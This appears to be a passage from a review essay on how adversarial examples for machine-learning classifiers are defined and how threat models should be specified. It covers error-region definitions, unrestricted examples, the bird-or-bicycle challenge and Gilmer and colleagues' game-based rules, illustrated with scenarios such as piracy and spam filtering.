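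Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. They also describe a stricter definition by Suggala and colleagues, which requires the answer at $x'$ to be wrong by both the error-region and corrupted-instance tests, and then subtracts the ordinary error rate. On the line, with moves of up to 0.3 and the original threshold, this gives 25% minus 10%, or 15%. These are the inputs from 0.2 to 0.5, which the model gets right until somebody moves them. Of these measures, this one is probably the closest to what people mean by attacks.

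### A rule with too many conditions

The choice of definition can also change which models look robust. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" only when certain bits in a list are all on. Suppose the list has 100 bits and the right answer is "yes" when 20 particular bits are on, but the model has learned to require all 100. On random lists the model is wrong only about once in a million, because both the right answer and the model's answer are almost always "no".

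An attacker has to turn on every bit that is off, about 50 on average, to change the model's answer. Making the model wrong requires turning on only the missing bits among the 20 that matter, about 10 on average, because the right answer is then "yes" while the model still outputs "no". The model therefore looks about five times as robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions as it does under the error-region definition.

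Diochnos and colleagues found that a textbook learning algorithm called FIND-S often ends up in this position. It starts by requiring every bit and drops a requirement only when a "yes" example shows that it isn't needed. If such examples are one in a million, the training data may not contain any.

A practical drawback of the error region definition is that someone has to know the right answer at $x'$. This is easy for bits and numbers, where the researcher made up the rule, and hard for photographs. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other two definitions may serve as approximations when the true answer at $x'$ isn't available, but they want to keep the definition separate from the method of estimating it.

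### Whether a perfect model can be vulnerable

Some theorems state that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high-dimensional spaces. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reviews these results and explains that the meaning of such a theorem depends on how it defines an adversarial example.

Theorems that use the error-region definition apply only to models that already make some mistakes, because under this definition an attacker can do nothing against a classifier that is never wrong. For random strings of 10,000 bits, for example, Diochnos and colleagues proved that an attacker can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50% by changing at most about 117 bits in each string. Shafahi and colleagues instead used the prediction-change definition, and proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable even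 for perfect classifiers when the data are spread widely enough.

The two results are compatible. If a model is right everywhere, its answer changes exactly where the right answer changes. The theorem by Shafahi and colleagues then implies that most inputs lie close to others with a different right answer. That is a fact about the task, and calling it a vulnerability seems misleading.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that the error-region definition "makes sense only for non-ideal classifiers", which they seem to consider a limitation. Diochnos and colleagues consider it expected, since nobody can trick a model into a mistake if it never makes any. The second view is better if the goal is to avoid mistakes.

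According to the review, the choice of definition matters less in practice, because accurate models usually classify the original correctly and small changes rarely alter the right answer, so the three definitions nearly coincide. The review questions more strongly whether the theorems describe real pictures at all. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy much smaller regions than most of the proofs assume, though adversarial examples still became easier to make as the resolution increased.

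Defining adversarial examples by a change in prediction remains popular in theoretical work because the definition doesn't require correct answers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for untrained networks with random weights, one step of a standard search flips the sign of the output with a probability of at least 95%. The paper's introduction defines adversarial examples by a wrong output, but the theorem can only establish a changed one, because a network without a task has no right answers.

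### The ordinary errors inside robust accuracy

The standard score for defences is robust accuracy, which Salvatore and colleagues define as the share of test images for which the network gives the original image's correct label under every permitted change. This is the corrupted-instance definition, but it counts successes instead of failures. Leaving the image unchanged is also permitted, so an image that the network gets wrong from the start counts as a failure of robustness.

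Ordinary errors can make up a large share of a model's failures under attack. The defended CIFAR-100 models that Bunzel compared averaged 32.1% accuracy under attack, so they failed on 67.9% of the pictures. They misclassified 33.4% of the pictures before anyone altered them, which accounts for about half of the failures. For CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy is higher, ordinary errors account for about 27% of the failures. The assumption that models usually classify the original correctly is therefore weakest for some of the models whose robustness researchers most want to measure.

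Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, require an adversarial example to start from an input that the model classifies correctly, so a photograph that the model already gets wrong has no adversarial examples. But their definition of adversarial robustness also requires the model to classify the original correctly, so the model still counts as not robust on that photograph. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether attacks fool the model or it was never very accurate.

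### The norm ball as a way of carrying labels

All three definitions also depend on which points count as near $x$. For images, researchers usually use a norm ball, the set of points within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ by some mathematical measure. Goodfellow calls this a "toy game" and compares it to drosophila, the fruit fly that biologists study because it is convenient.

Within the ball, testers can reuse a photograph's label for the unlabelled points around it. Goodfellow recommends making the ball as large as possible without including images of another class, which amounts to choosing $\epsilon$ so that truth proximity holds. The corrupted-instance test, which needs only the original label, then gives the same result as the error-region test, which would need a new label for every altered image.

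As a model of which images are similar, the norm ball does badly. The MNIST pictures of handwritten digits have $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. Imagine a picture of that size with vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black and white. If somebody shifts it sideways by one pixel, every black pixel becomes white and every white one black. The straight-line distance between the two pictures is

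$$\sqrt{784 \times 1^2} = 28$$

which is the greatest possible distance between any two pictures of this size, and yet they look the same. A digit has fewer edges, so a shift moves it less far, but pixels along the edge of a stroke may still change from almost 0 to almost 1. That is well outside the usual limit of 0.3 per pixel.

Two images equally far from an original can also look very different from each other. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.1 moves it by $0.1 \times 28 = 2.8$ and leaves it easy to read, while the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison are 2.83 apart. Measuring only the largest change to any pixel avoids this problem but creates others. By that measure, changing one pixel by 0.3 moves a picture as far as changing all 784 pixels by 0.3.

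Goodfellow could accept all of this, since he says the aim isn't to model what people perceive. He would replace the ball with anything that labels more points or better describes a real threat. For malware, he suggests looking at code changes that preserve what the program does.

He himself reports a more damaging problem for his defence of the norm ball. He had hoped that a simple method would do well both inside the ball, where researchers can measure performance, and outside it, where they can't. But by 2018 the best results came from training models directly for the score inside the ball, and these defences didn't carry over to other kinds of change. Knowing the labels inside the ball is useful for research mainly if success there predicts success elsewhere, and by then it had not done so.

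### Which of two neighbours is the adversarial one

Distance is the same in both directions, so if $x'$ is near $x$, then $x$ is near $x'$. Mu and Lim point out the awkward consequence that if a model gets the original input wrong and a neighbour right, the original may be the adversarial example "from the perspective of the neighbour".

On the line, the model is wrong at 0.15 and right at 0.25. If the input moves from 0.25 to 0.15, all three definitions count 0.15 as an adversarial example. If it moves from 0.15 to 0.25, only prediction change counts 0.25 as one. The model is right at 0.25, but prediction change requires just that the model's answer differ between the two nearby points, whichever answer is wrong.

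Mu and Lim keep their definition despite the ambiguity. It requires the model to be right about the starting point, so it doesn't count the move from 0.15 to 0.25. But it counts 0.15 as an adversarial example only if the starting point is one like 0.25, and the starting point depends on what happens to be in the test set.

ResNet-50 misclassifies one of the dragonfly photographs in ImageNet-A. A slight alteration would presumably correct the error, since Szegedy and colleagues could get every image they tried classified under a label of their choice. If the test set had contained the altered picture instead, the naturalist's untouched photograph would be its adversarial example under a definition without an intent condition. It would not be one under an intent-based definition, because the naturalist wasn't trying to fool anything. But applying an intent-based definition requires knowing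 the photograph's history, which the formal definitions leave out.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Both the starting point and the ball disappear in a definition by Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, and let $c(x)$ be the label that people give. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

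$$\{x \in \mathcal{O} : f(x) \ne c(x)\}$$

This definition covers the model's error region, limited to realistic images. It includes every ordinary error on a realistic photograph, so for a model with a test error of 1%, about one in a hundred test pictures is an unrestricted adversarial example. Song and colleagues present their idea as a new threat model and discuss what attackers might want, but their formula has no term for an attacker.

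Without a labelled photograph nearby, they needed another way to know the right answer. For handwritten digits, their attack works as follows:

1. Train a generative network, which draws a digit when given a label and a list of random numbers.
2. Request a 3, for example, and adjust the random numbers until the target classifier calls the drawing something else. A second classifier has to go on recognising a 3, and the numbers have to stay close to their starting values.
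3. Show the drawing to five paid workers, who can also reject it as not a proper digit, and take the majority answer.

The workers were reliable, with majority answers that matched the known label on 99.6% of ordinary digits.

Song and colleagues tried the attack on two classifiers with defences certified by mathematical proof. The proofs guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool one classifier on at most 35.0% of digits and the other on at most 5.8%. They reported success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%, respectively. They note that this doesn't refute the proofs, which cover only small changes to existing pictures.

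Song and colleagues' success rates measure how often workers saw the requested digit in drawings that the classifier had already failed to label as requested. The rates show that a search can find many drawings that workers label as requested and the classifier doesn't, but not that the classifiers fail on 88.8% of new digits. For 1s, the workers agreed with the request only 48.3% and 57.3% of the time, so many of those drawings were bad 1s, and the classifier may have been right about some of them.

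In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) argue that even an "unrestricted" example must keep the meaning of the original, or the attack loses its purpose. They replace the single original image with a concept, represented as a probability distribution over images. The concept might be a particular corgi in any pose and against any background. The attack then searches for a picture of that corgi that the classifier gives a wrong label chosen by the attacker.

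Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a single starting picture is the narrowest possible concept. The user decides how broad to make the concept, which can cover a whole class, such as all corgis. With a concept that broad, the definition comes close to Song and colleagues', and an ordinary photograph of a corgi would fit it if the photograph happened to get the chosen wrong label.

### The bird-or-bicycle challenge

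Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, used the same name for a contest without a norm ball. Two of them, Brown and Olsson, announced it that September on Google's research blog. Their post, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018), uses OpenAI's intent-based definition, but under the contest rules intent plays no part in judging an image.

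The task was to tell birds from bicycles. A defender would submit a model that answered "bird" or "bicycle" or declined to answer. Attackers would get its code and could send it any picture. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed that the picture plainly showed one of the two and the model answered with the other. One such mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

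These rules avoid much of the trouble over what counts as correct. The organisers discarded any image the judges found unclear, such as a bird riding a bicycle, so an image had a right answer only if the judges were unanimous. Models could also decline to classify any attacker's image, as long as they answered correctly on 80% of a private set of clean ones. Brown and colleagues wanted systems that never make confident mistakes, which they wrote would protect against accidents as well as attacks, so leaving intent out suited their aim.

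The full contest was to begin once somebody had beaten a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two made small changes to pixels, and the third shifted and rotated pictures. The contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists a December 2019 submission by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% on all three. According to a status note from April 2020, in a copy kept by the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking this result and preparing to launch the full contest.

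It seems they never did. Good First Issue's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the repository's last change. The perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of how the contest would have gone, because defenders knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had predicted that many defences would do well against the fixed attacks but fail against others.

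### What measurement gains and security loses

Leaving intent out of the definition makes results repeatable. Two laboratories that run the same attack on the same model and images should get nearly the same robust accuracy, and neither has to decide whether the person using an adversarial image is an attacker.

The drawback is that these definitions also leave out whether anyone could carry out the attack. Diochnos and colleagues note that their definitions of risk count a point $x'$ if it exists, even when finding it would take an impossible amount of computation. They also note that the definitions assume an adversary who knows everything about the model and the right answers. Mu and Lim estimate that a single handwritten digit can have more than $10^{200}$ neighbours, and one wrong answer among them is enough for the model to fail on that digit.

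Some researchers instead measure the share of neighbouring inputs that a model gets wrong, and tolerate a small share. Mu and Lim propose a statistical test of this kind. The measure suits a camera subject to random interference, where a rare failure may be acceptable. It is much less reassuring against an attacker who can search for the rare failure and send it every time.

None of these scores shows who would want the mistake or what would happen to them if an attempt failed. A robust accuracy of 50% could imply very different risks at a guarded door and in a spam filter. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to describe at least one convincing situation where those rules apply, which a formal definition can't provide.

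Testers don't need to know the intent behind each input to run a security test. Biggio and colleagues described an attacker's goal, knowledge and powers, and could then check whether each file got past the classifier. The attacker's purpose affects which inputs the test should include and which mistakes matter most. Once testers have settled those questions, they can mark each answer right or wrong without knowing who sent the input.

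## The 2018 proposal to state the rules of the game

Gilmer and colleagues propose that researchers specify the attacker's goals and capabilities before testing a defence. They keep OpenAI's intent-based definition but make little use of it. They describe adversarial examples as arising in a game between a defender, who has trained a model to make predictions, and an attacker, who supplies inputs to make it fail. The rules specify what the attacker wants, what she knows about the model, which inputs she may supply, who moves first, and whether the game repeats.

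The proposal attaches intent to the player instead of the input. A tester no longer has to work out why somebody sent a particular photograph, because under the rules one player is the attacker and everything she sends counts as an attempted attack. The lecturer who uploads the altered panda to a photo album is not a player, so the upload doesn't count as an attack.

Gilmer and colleagues think only some sets of rules are worth studying. They want the attacker's goals to come from real systems, and they exclude trivial games, in which some practical attack or defence always succeeds. For instance, if the attacker could overwrite the model's answer, no defence could help.

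*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, a claim that a model resists adversarial examples is often either impossible to refute, because the developers can dismiss any failure by saying the attacker changed the input too much, or trivially easy to refute, because any misclassified input counts against it.

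### Earlier taxonomies

Security researchers had described attackers in this way for years. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks along three axes, using software that detects network intrusions as its example. The first axis is influence. A "causative" attack changes the training data, while an "exploratory" attack looks for weaknesses in the trained system without interfering with training. The second is the type of harm. An attack on integrity gets an intrusion past the software, and an attack on availability causes so many errors that the software becomes unusable. The third is specificity, which is whether the attacker needs one particular intrusion to get through or will accept any.

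Gilmer and colleagues extend the exploratory part of this scheme and leave out attacks on training data. They also have no separate rule for attacks on availability, so their framework describes some protests poorly. For example, the activists who put traffic cones on robotaxis wanted to stop the service, and they could do that without causing a labelling error.

In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues turned the scheme into a formal game. For exploratory attacks, it runs as follows:

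1. The defender chooses a learning procedure $H$.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure $A$ for producing inputs.
3. The defender's procedure turns a training set $X$ into a model, $f = H(X)$.
4. The attacker's procedure uses whatever she knows about $X$ and $f$ to produce a distribution of inputs, $P_E = A(X, f)$.
5. The players take a sample $E$ from that distribution and add up the cost of the model's answers:

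$$\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C\bigl(x, f(x), y\bigr)$$

The cost $C$ depends on the input, the model's answer and the correct answer $y$, so some mistakes can count more than others. Barreno and colleagues mention a merchant who wants a security system to mistake a rival shop's customers for intruders and block them. The merchant gains when the system rejects harmless traffic, whereas a virus writer gains when it accepts harmful traffic. Gilmer and colleagues count each answer as either right or wrong, which is easier to work with but ignores this difference.

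In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) asked designers to specify the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability, and then to work out her best strategy, assuming she is rational. They applied the method to spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection. Knowing the adversary is also the first of three "golden rules" in *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's retrospective.

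Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, adapted the approach to neural networks and listed four goals for an attacker: make the model less confident, cause any wrong answer, produce some input that gets a chosen wrong answer, and make one particular input get a chosen wrong answer. The last two differ only in where the attacker must start. Gilmer and colleagues treat the starting point as a separate rule, which makes it easier to see when an attacker could avoid a difficult input by picking another.

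### The attacker's goal and knowledge

In the 2018 rules, an attack is "untargeted" if any wrong answer will do and "targeted" if the attacker needs a specific one. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a secure building with face recognition. She needs the system to mistake her for somebody with permission to enter, not just for somebody else.

Barreno and colleagues use "targeted" differently. Their targeted attacker needs a particular input to get through, such as an advertisement a client has paid for, while an "indiscriminate" spammer will send whichever advertisement works. In the 2018 terminology, both spammers are untargeted, because neither cares how the filter errs as long as the message arrives.

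The attacker's gain needn't equal the defender's loss. In his lecture, Goodfellow recommends writing a cost function for each player, because a defender may want as many correct answers as possible while the attacker benefits from only a few specific mistakes. If a spam filter labels a legitimate newsletter as spam, the mistake hurts the defender but may not help the spammer.

Gilmer and colleagues describe two main cases for what the attacker knows. In the "white box" case, the attacker knows the model's internal workings and its training data. In the "black box" case, she doesn't, but she can send inputs and see the labels that come back. A stricter version limits how many inputs she can send. Papernot and colleagues had already described an even weaker attacker, who can collect pairs of inputs and outputs but can't choose the inputs.

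Goodfellow complains that researchers use "black box" inconsistently and says they should state exactly what access the attacker has. This includes whether she knows what task the model performs and which learning algorithm the defender used, and whether a query shows her only the model's answer or also its probabilities. An attacker who sees that a change has reduced the probability of "spam" from 99% to 90% knows that she is making progress, which she couldn't tell from the word "spam" alone.

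Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker when in doubt, following common practice in computer security. Gilmer and colleagues quote a warning that this can make a model of the attacker too pessimistic. For example, a social media company might ban an account the first time it uploads a pornographic picture, so it may be realistic to assume that an attacker gets only a few attempts. Defences usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a company that overestimates the attacker may make its service worse for everybody else.

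### Who moves first

An attacker moves first if she commits to a method before the defender builds the model. The defender can then collect examples and train the model on them. Suppose a video platform can tune its copyright detector to recognise either cropped films or films re-recorded from a television screen. The detector misses 5% of the kind it is tuned for and 60% of the other kind.

If the pirates commit to cropping first, the platform tunes the detector for cropped films and misses 5%. If the platform commits first, the pirates use the method the detector isn't tuned for, and it misses 60%. Pirates who move first can do better by using each method half the time. The detector then misses 32.5% whichever way the platform tunes it, which is still much less than the 60% it misses when the pirates move second.

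The same holds in general. Let $L(f, a)$ be the share of attacks that succeed when the defender uses model $f$ and the attacker uses method $a$. If the attacker wants this share to be high and the defender wants it to be low, then

$$\max_a \min_f L(f, a) \;\le\; \min_f \max_a L(f, a)$$

On the left, the attacker moves first and the defender responds; on the right, the order is reversed. A player never does worse by moving second than by moving first, and the left and right sides are equal only if the first player has a choice that the second can't exploit. A single detector that recognised both kinds of film equally well would remove the pirates' advantage.

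Goodfellow's example of an attacker who moves first is a website that uses text CAPTCHAs, pictures of distorted letters meant to keep out automated programs. The website is the attacker because it is trying to fool a model. It has to publish its distortions, so anyone who wants to get past them can train a network on samples. Goodfellow says programs have been able to read these puzzles since 2013.

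Full access to the model implies that the defender has moved first, because the attacker can't study a model that doesn't exist yet. According to Goodfellow, many papers never mention who moves first but imply it by studying attackers with full access.

Some disputes about defences may come from different assumptions about who moves first. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had often worked well against attackers who didn't know about them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that Carlini and Wagner showed that several weren't "proactive" defences, which have to anticipate the attack. They add that the paper didn't discuss whether the detectors had any value as "reactive" defences, which respond to attacks already in use. A company that can retrain its detector every day might find a reactive defence useful as long as attackers are slow to adapt. Gilmer and colleagues think that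 clearer rules might have avoided this cycle of claims and refutations.

### When the game repeats

Spammers and filter designers keep responding to each other, so spam filtering has no single first move. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) use spam sent as images as a typical example of such an arms race. In the reactive version, the spammer analyses the filter and devises an attack, then the designer studies the attack and adds features or retrains the filter. In the proactive version, before releasing the filter, the designer models the spammer, simulates an attack, measures the damage and develops a countermeasure if the damage is serious enough.

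In their 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues claim that proactive design typically delays each step of the arms race without ending the race, because the attacker needs more time, skill and resources to find the next weakness.

In the repeated game that Barreno and colleagues describe, the players try to keep their total losses low over many rounds and can use everything they learned in earlier ones. The defender opens by choosing a learning procedure, which need not produce a fixed model. For example, the defender can choose to retrain every night on the spam that users reported. So a defender who has to commit first can still commit to adapting, although an attacker who knows the schedule can send most of her spam just after the retraining.

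### Five action spaces

The action space is the set of inputs that the attacker may supply. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five.

| Action space | Starting point | Requirement | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random example that the attacker doesn't choose | A human can't detect any change | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random example that the attacker doesn't choose | The content stays the same, such as a picture of one particular person | Pirated pay-per-view streams; abusive images of a particular person |
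| Non-suspicious input | None required | A human would take it for a real input | Voice assistants; a banned person passing guards and cameras |
| Content-constrained input | None required | It carries some required content, such as any cat or a working virus | Spam; malware; prohibited uploads |
| Unconstrained input | None required | None | A stolen phone with face unlock |

The five spaces can't all be ranked from weak attackers to strong ones. The second space includes everything in the first, because a change that nobody can detect always preserves the content. But the third and fourth spaces overlap without either containing the other. An e-mail that delivers an advertisement but looks like obvious spam belongs only to the fourth, while a bland message about lunch that looks real but advertises nothing belongs only to the third.

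Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that somebody would want to attack with indistinguishable perturbations because any visible change would ruin the attack. They found attackers who would benefit from subtlety, since a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may work longer before anyone discovers it. But if the subtle attack fails, such an attacker can still make a larger change or start from a different input.

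In two of the proposal's scenarios, the attacker has to alter an image or video while preserving its content. In one, a pirate streams a boxing match to people who haven't paid for it. In the other, a harasser tries to get compromising images of a particular person past a social media site's automatic filter. The person has to remain recognisable, but the harasser doesn't need to hide the edits.

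The voice assistant scenario is the weakest of the scenarios for non-suspicious inputs. An attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement, so that a device in somebody's home unlocks a door or buys something. Gilmer and colleagues admit that the example works only if somebody is listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind the device announcing that it has unlocked the door would hardly mind the recording sounding strange, so her choice of input would be unconstrained.

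The scenario with guards is more convincing. Several people are banned from an area, and they want to get any one of the group inside. Cameras compare visitors' faces with a list of those banned. The guards don't know who is on the list, but they make sure that every visitor's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The group can use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without guards, they could wear anything that fooled the cameras.

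Content-constrained attackers are the most familiar. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch. A virus writer can rewrite the program completely as long as it still runs and does its damage, and human perception may not matter. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "content troll", who wants to get objectionable material of any kind onto a social media service.

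A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything and doesn't care what the object looks like to people. She may still have to build a mask or print a picture, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical limits as a separate matter that can apply to any of the five spaces. They cite a press report of hackers who claimed to have beaten face unlock on Apple's iPhone X.

### Starting points and human observers

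The content troll and the harasser may face the same filter, but the troll has an easier task because he can choose his starting picture. Suppose the filter misses 2% of prohibited pictures and its errors are independent. A troll with 100 unaltered pictures has a chance of $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, of getting at least one past the filter. A harasser with one picture of his victim has a 2% chance unless he alters it. A test that starts from random pictures and doesn't let the attacker choose among them would underestimate the troll's chance of success.

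Some attacks have no meaningful starting point. A spammer who designs an image from scratch hasn't altered anything. A disguise does alter a face, but the difference from the original matters only if somebody saw the face beforehand.

The people who see or hear an input also limit what the attacker can do, though they don't always oppose her. Viewers of the pirated match are her allies and will put up with a cropped picture because they want to watch the fight. People who come across the harasser's post are neither allies nor opponents, but he needs them to recognise the victim. The guards at the entrance are opponents and will stop anyone whose face looks wrong. A thief who unlocks a phone in private has no observers, so he doesn't face this limit.

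The same change can therefore work for one attacker and fail for another. A thick coloured border wouldn't bother the boxing fans, but a visitor with a coloured frame around his face would immediately get the guards' attention. Asking whether "a human" would notice the change doesn't distinguish these cases, so the rules have to specify which people see the input and what they want.

### The rules for a pirated boxing match

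Gilmer and colleagues give some of the rules for the pay-per-view scenario. The attack is untargeted, the pirate has to preserve the content, and the viewers are on his side. They don't specify what he knows or who moves first, so the remaining entries below are plausible assumptions that the streaming platform would have to check.

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Defender's task | Decide whether a stream matches the protected broadcast |
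| Attacker's goal | Any error that keeps the stream running, which here means the answer "no match" |
| Knowledge | No access to the detector's code or training data, but a limited number of test uploads |
| Starting point | The broadcast of this match |
| Action space | Any alteration that leaves the match enjoyable to watch |
| Human observers | Viewers who want the pirate to succeed |
| Order of play | The platform installs its detector first, and the pirate then chooses his alterations |
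| Repetition | The pirate can restart a blocked stream during the match, and the platform can retrain before the next one |

The pirate's starting point doesn't quite fit the definition of a content-preserving perturbation, because that definition gives the attacker a random example and the pirate needs tonight's match. The platform could still use past matches as random examples for testing, since the pirate doesn't choose which match people want to see.

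These rules change what the platform should measure. A test that caps the change to each pixel would exclude most of what pirates do. Gilmer and colleagues report that real pirates crop the picture, re-film a television screen or use more inventive transformations. The platform would learn more by applying such alterations to past matches and asking people whether they would still watch the result.

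The number of attempts matters too. Suppose the detector catches 90% of altered streams, and the pirate starts 20 streams with different alterations. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that at least one stream survives is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Viewers need only one stream to watch the match, so a 90% detection rate gives little protection.

Time is also part of the game. Retraining on the pirate's streams will help with the next match, but if it takes until the next morning, it comes too late for this one, and the platform loses the usual advantage of responding to a known attack. The platform also has to avoid blocking legitimate streams. A detector that blocked every video of two people boxing would stop the pirate, but it would also block a local gym that streams its own training sessions.

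### Disputes that the rules settle

In the game, it matters whether the attacker supplied an input, not whether she designed it. If the rules let her choose her starting point, she can send an unaltered photograph that the model gets wrong, and the tester doesn't have to decide whether choosing it counts as "designing" it.

The word "attacker" also causes less trouble as the name of a role in the game. Researchers can play the attacker without wishing anybody harm, and so can the photographers who alter their pictures of protesters. A failed attempt is still a move in the game, so testers can report an error rate without first deciding whether unsuccessful inputs are adversarial examples.

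The game may not require the attacker to have intent. In the formal version by Barreno and colleagues, the attacker consists only of a cost function and a procedure for producing inputs. An optimiser that exploits errors in a reward model could fill that role, with a high score as its goal and the answers that the language model can write as its action space. If so, researchers could analyse this game in the same way as one with a human attacker, and intent would mainly help them decide which games to study.

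But the rules apply to tests, and an investigator can't use them to determine what happened on a real road. If a car misreads a damaged stop sign, somebody still has to find out whether a vandal or a storm damaged it, because writing down what an attacker would want doesn't establish that there was one.

### Disputes that the rules leave open

The rules also presuppose a known correct answer, the $y$ in the cost formula above. Barreno and colleagues assume that the defender has some way to obtain it, such as manual labelling or watching what a suspicious program does on a test system. This works well for malware, because a virus either does damage or doesn't. But the makers of a self-driving car can't use this assumption to determine how their model should label a stop sign covered by a plastic bag.

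The requirement that the attacker preserve the content has a similar problem. Gilmer and colleagues concede that there is "no obvious function" for deciding whether a change preserves the content. Some of the best automatic measures of image similarity rely on neural networks, the kind of model under test, so an attacker might fool the measure as well as the defender's model. Zhang and colleagues, whose attack has to preserve a concept such as a particular corgi, call concepts "inherently abstract and subjective" and leave the user to define them.

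The attacker's goal narrows down who should judge. The pirate needs viewers to keep watching, so boxing fans should decide whether a cropped match is still worth watching. For the harasser, the judges might be the victim's friends and colleagues, who could recognise a blurred face that a stranger couldn't. A test that scores every attack as a success or a failure also needs a threshold for how many judges must agree. If 60% of fans would watch a badly cropped match and 40% would switch it off, the pirate has lost only part of his audience.

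"Non-suspicious" is harder still, because it depends on how alert the observers are. Carlini, Wagner and others had produced voice commands that people couldn't understand. Carlini and Wagner later fooled speech-to-text software with recordings that were 99% similar to the originals. Gilmer and colleagues ask how much less suspicious a listener would find the nearly unchanged recording than a short burst of unintelligible noise. They answer that it depends on where the device is, since the burst might pass unnoticed in a noisy kitchen.

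Clear rules can still describe an unrealistic attacker. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) points out that a threat model defines a hypothetical attacker, who may have nothing to do with the attackers a particular system faces.

### Recommendations for future work

Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to motivate it with at least one real system, so that they don't invent attackers. They would prefer work that actually secures the system. Their good example is a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that could cope with deliberate misspellings of words common in spam. The filter still made mistakes, but it addressed a trick that spammers were using at the time. Researchers with no such system in mind can study small perturbations for other reasons, and Gilmer and colleagues advise them to present the work as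 basic research on machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues describe their own scenarios as sketches and don't claim to know all the relevant facts about the systems involved.

Under the 2018 proposal, developers whose defence increases the test error should explain why the intended users should accept that. The explanation should include how often they expect attacks and how harmful each kind of mistake is. For a spam filter, losing an important e-mail is worse than letting an advertisement through, so a defence that stops more spam by rejecting more legitimate mail may leave users worse off.

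They next recommend that testers collect several families of changes that preserve content, let developers train on some and hold back the others for the final test. For handwritten digits, a developer might train on pictures with lines drawn across them and altered backgrounds, and the tester might then swap black and white. This checks whether the model has learned to recognise digits under changes it hasn't seen or has only memorised the ones used in training.

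A model that fails on randomly chosen changes will also fail against an expert with full access who may use the same changes, because the expert can also choose at random. Passing this test is much weaker evidence of robustness, since, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge, random changes usually affect models less than changes an attacker has computed. They still consider held-out changes a more reliable measure than searching for the worst possible input, because the search can miss that input and make a weak defence look strong.

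The same reasoning gives a simple check on published results. If one attacker can do everything another can and more, a model can't truly be more robust against the stronger one. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results that show the opposite, such as higher accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model than against one who can only send queries. The stronger attack probably got stuck before it found the model's errors.

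Finally, "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" points out that defenders can protect a system without improving its model. A voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command. Face unlock on the iPhone X uses a depth map and a heat map as well as an ordinary picture, which makes some attacks harder. Social media companies can let users report prohibited pictures that the filter missed, which may make a weak filter acceptable. On the night of the boxing match, the platform's staff could look for unusually popular live streams, including those the detector has missed.

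## How well the rules fit real attackers and published research

Gilmer and colleagues also used their rules to survey papers that propose defences against small perturbations and present them as security research. Many of these papers never state the rules of their game, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred them from how each paper tested its defence. Well over fifty papers used nearly the same rules, which Gilmer and colleagues call the standard rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random example with a known label and may change it by at most $\epsilon$ in some mathematical distance.

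The survey covered only papers on small perturbations, so some of this agreement is unsurprising. Gilmer and colleagues exempted earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion, some of which had described attackers realistically. But the papers they criticised made strong claims about security. One called small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications" of neural networks.

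Gilmer and colleagues say, without giving a count, that such papers mentioned real examples only occasionally and almost never discussed them at length. They knew of no applied work that both used the standard rules to secure a real system and worked out who might attack it.

### Eighteen defences that were weaker than reported

In the usual test under the standard rules, the attacker searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the model's loss the most:

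$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y)$$

The tester then reports the share of examples that the model gets wrong after the change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbb{1}\bigl(f(x + \delta_{adv}) \ne y\bigr)\right]$$

Researchers often call this number "adversarial robustness", although a higher value means the model is less robust. In some papers it is the only measure of success.

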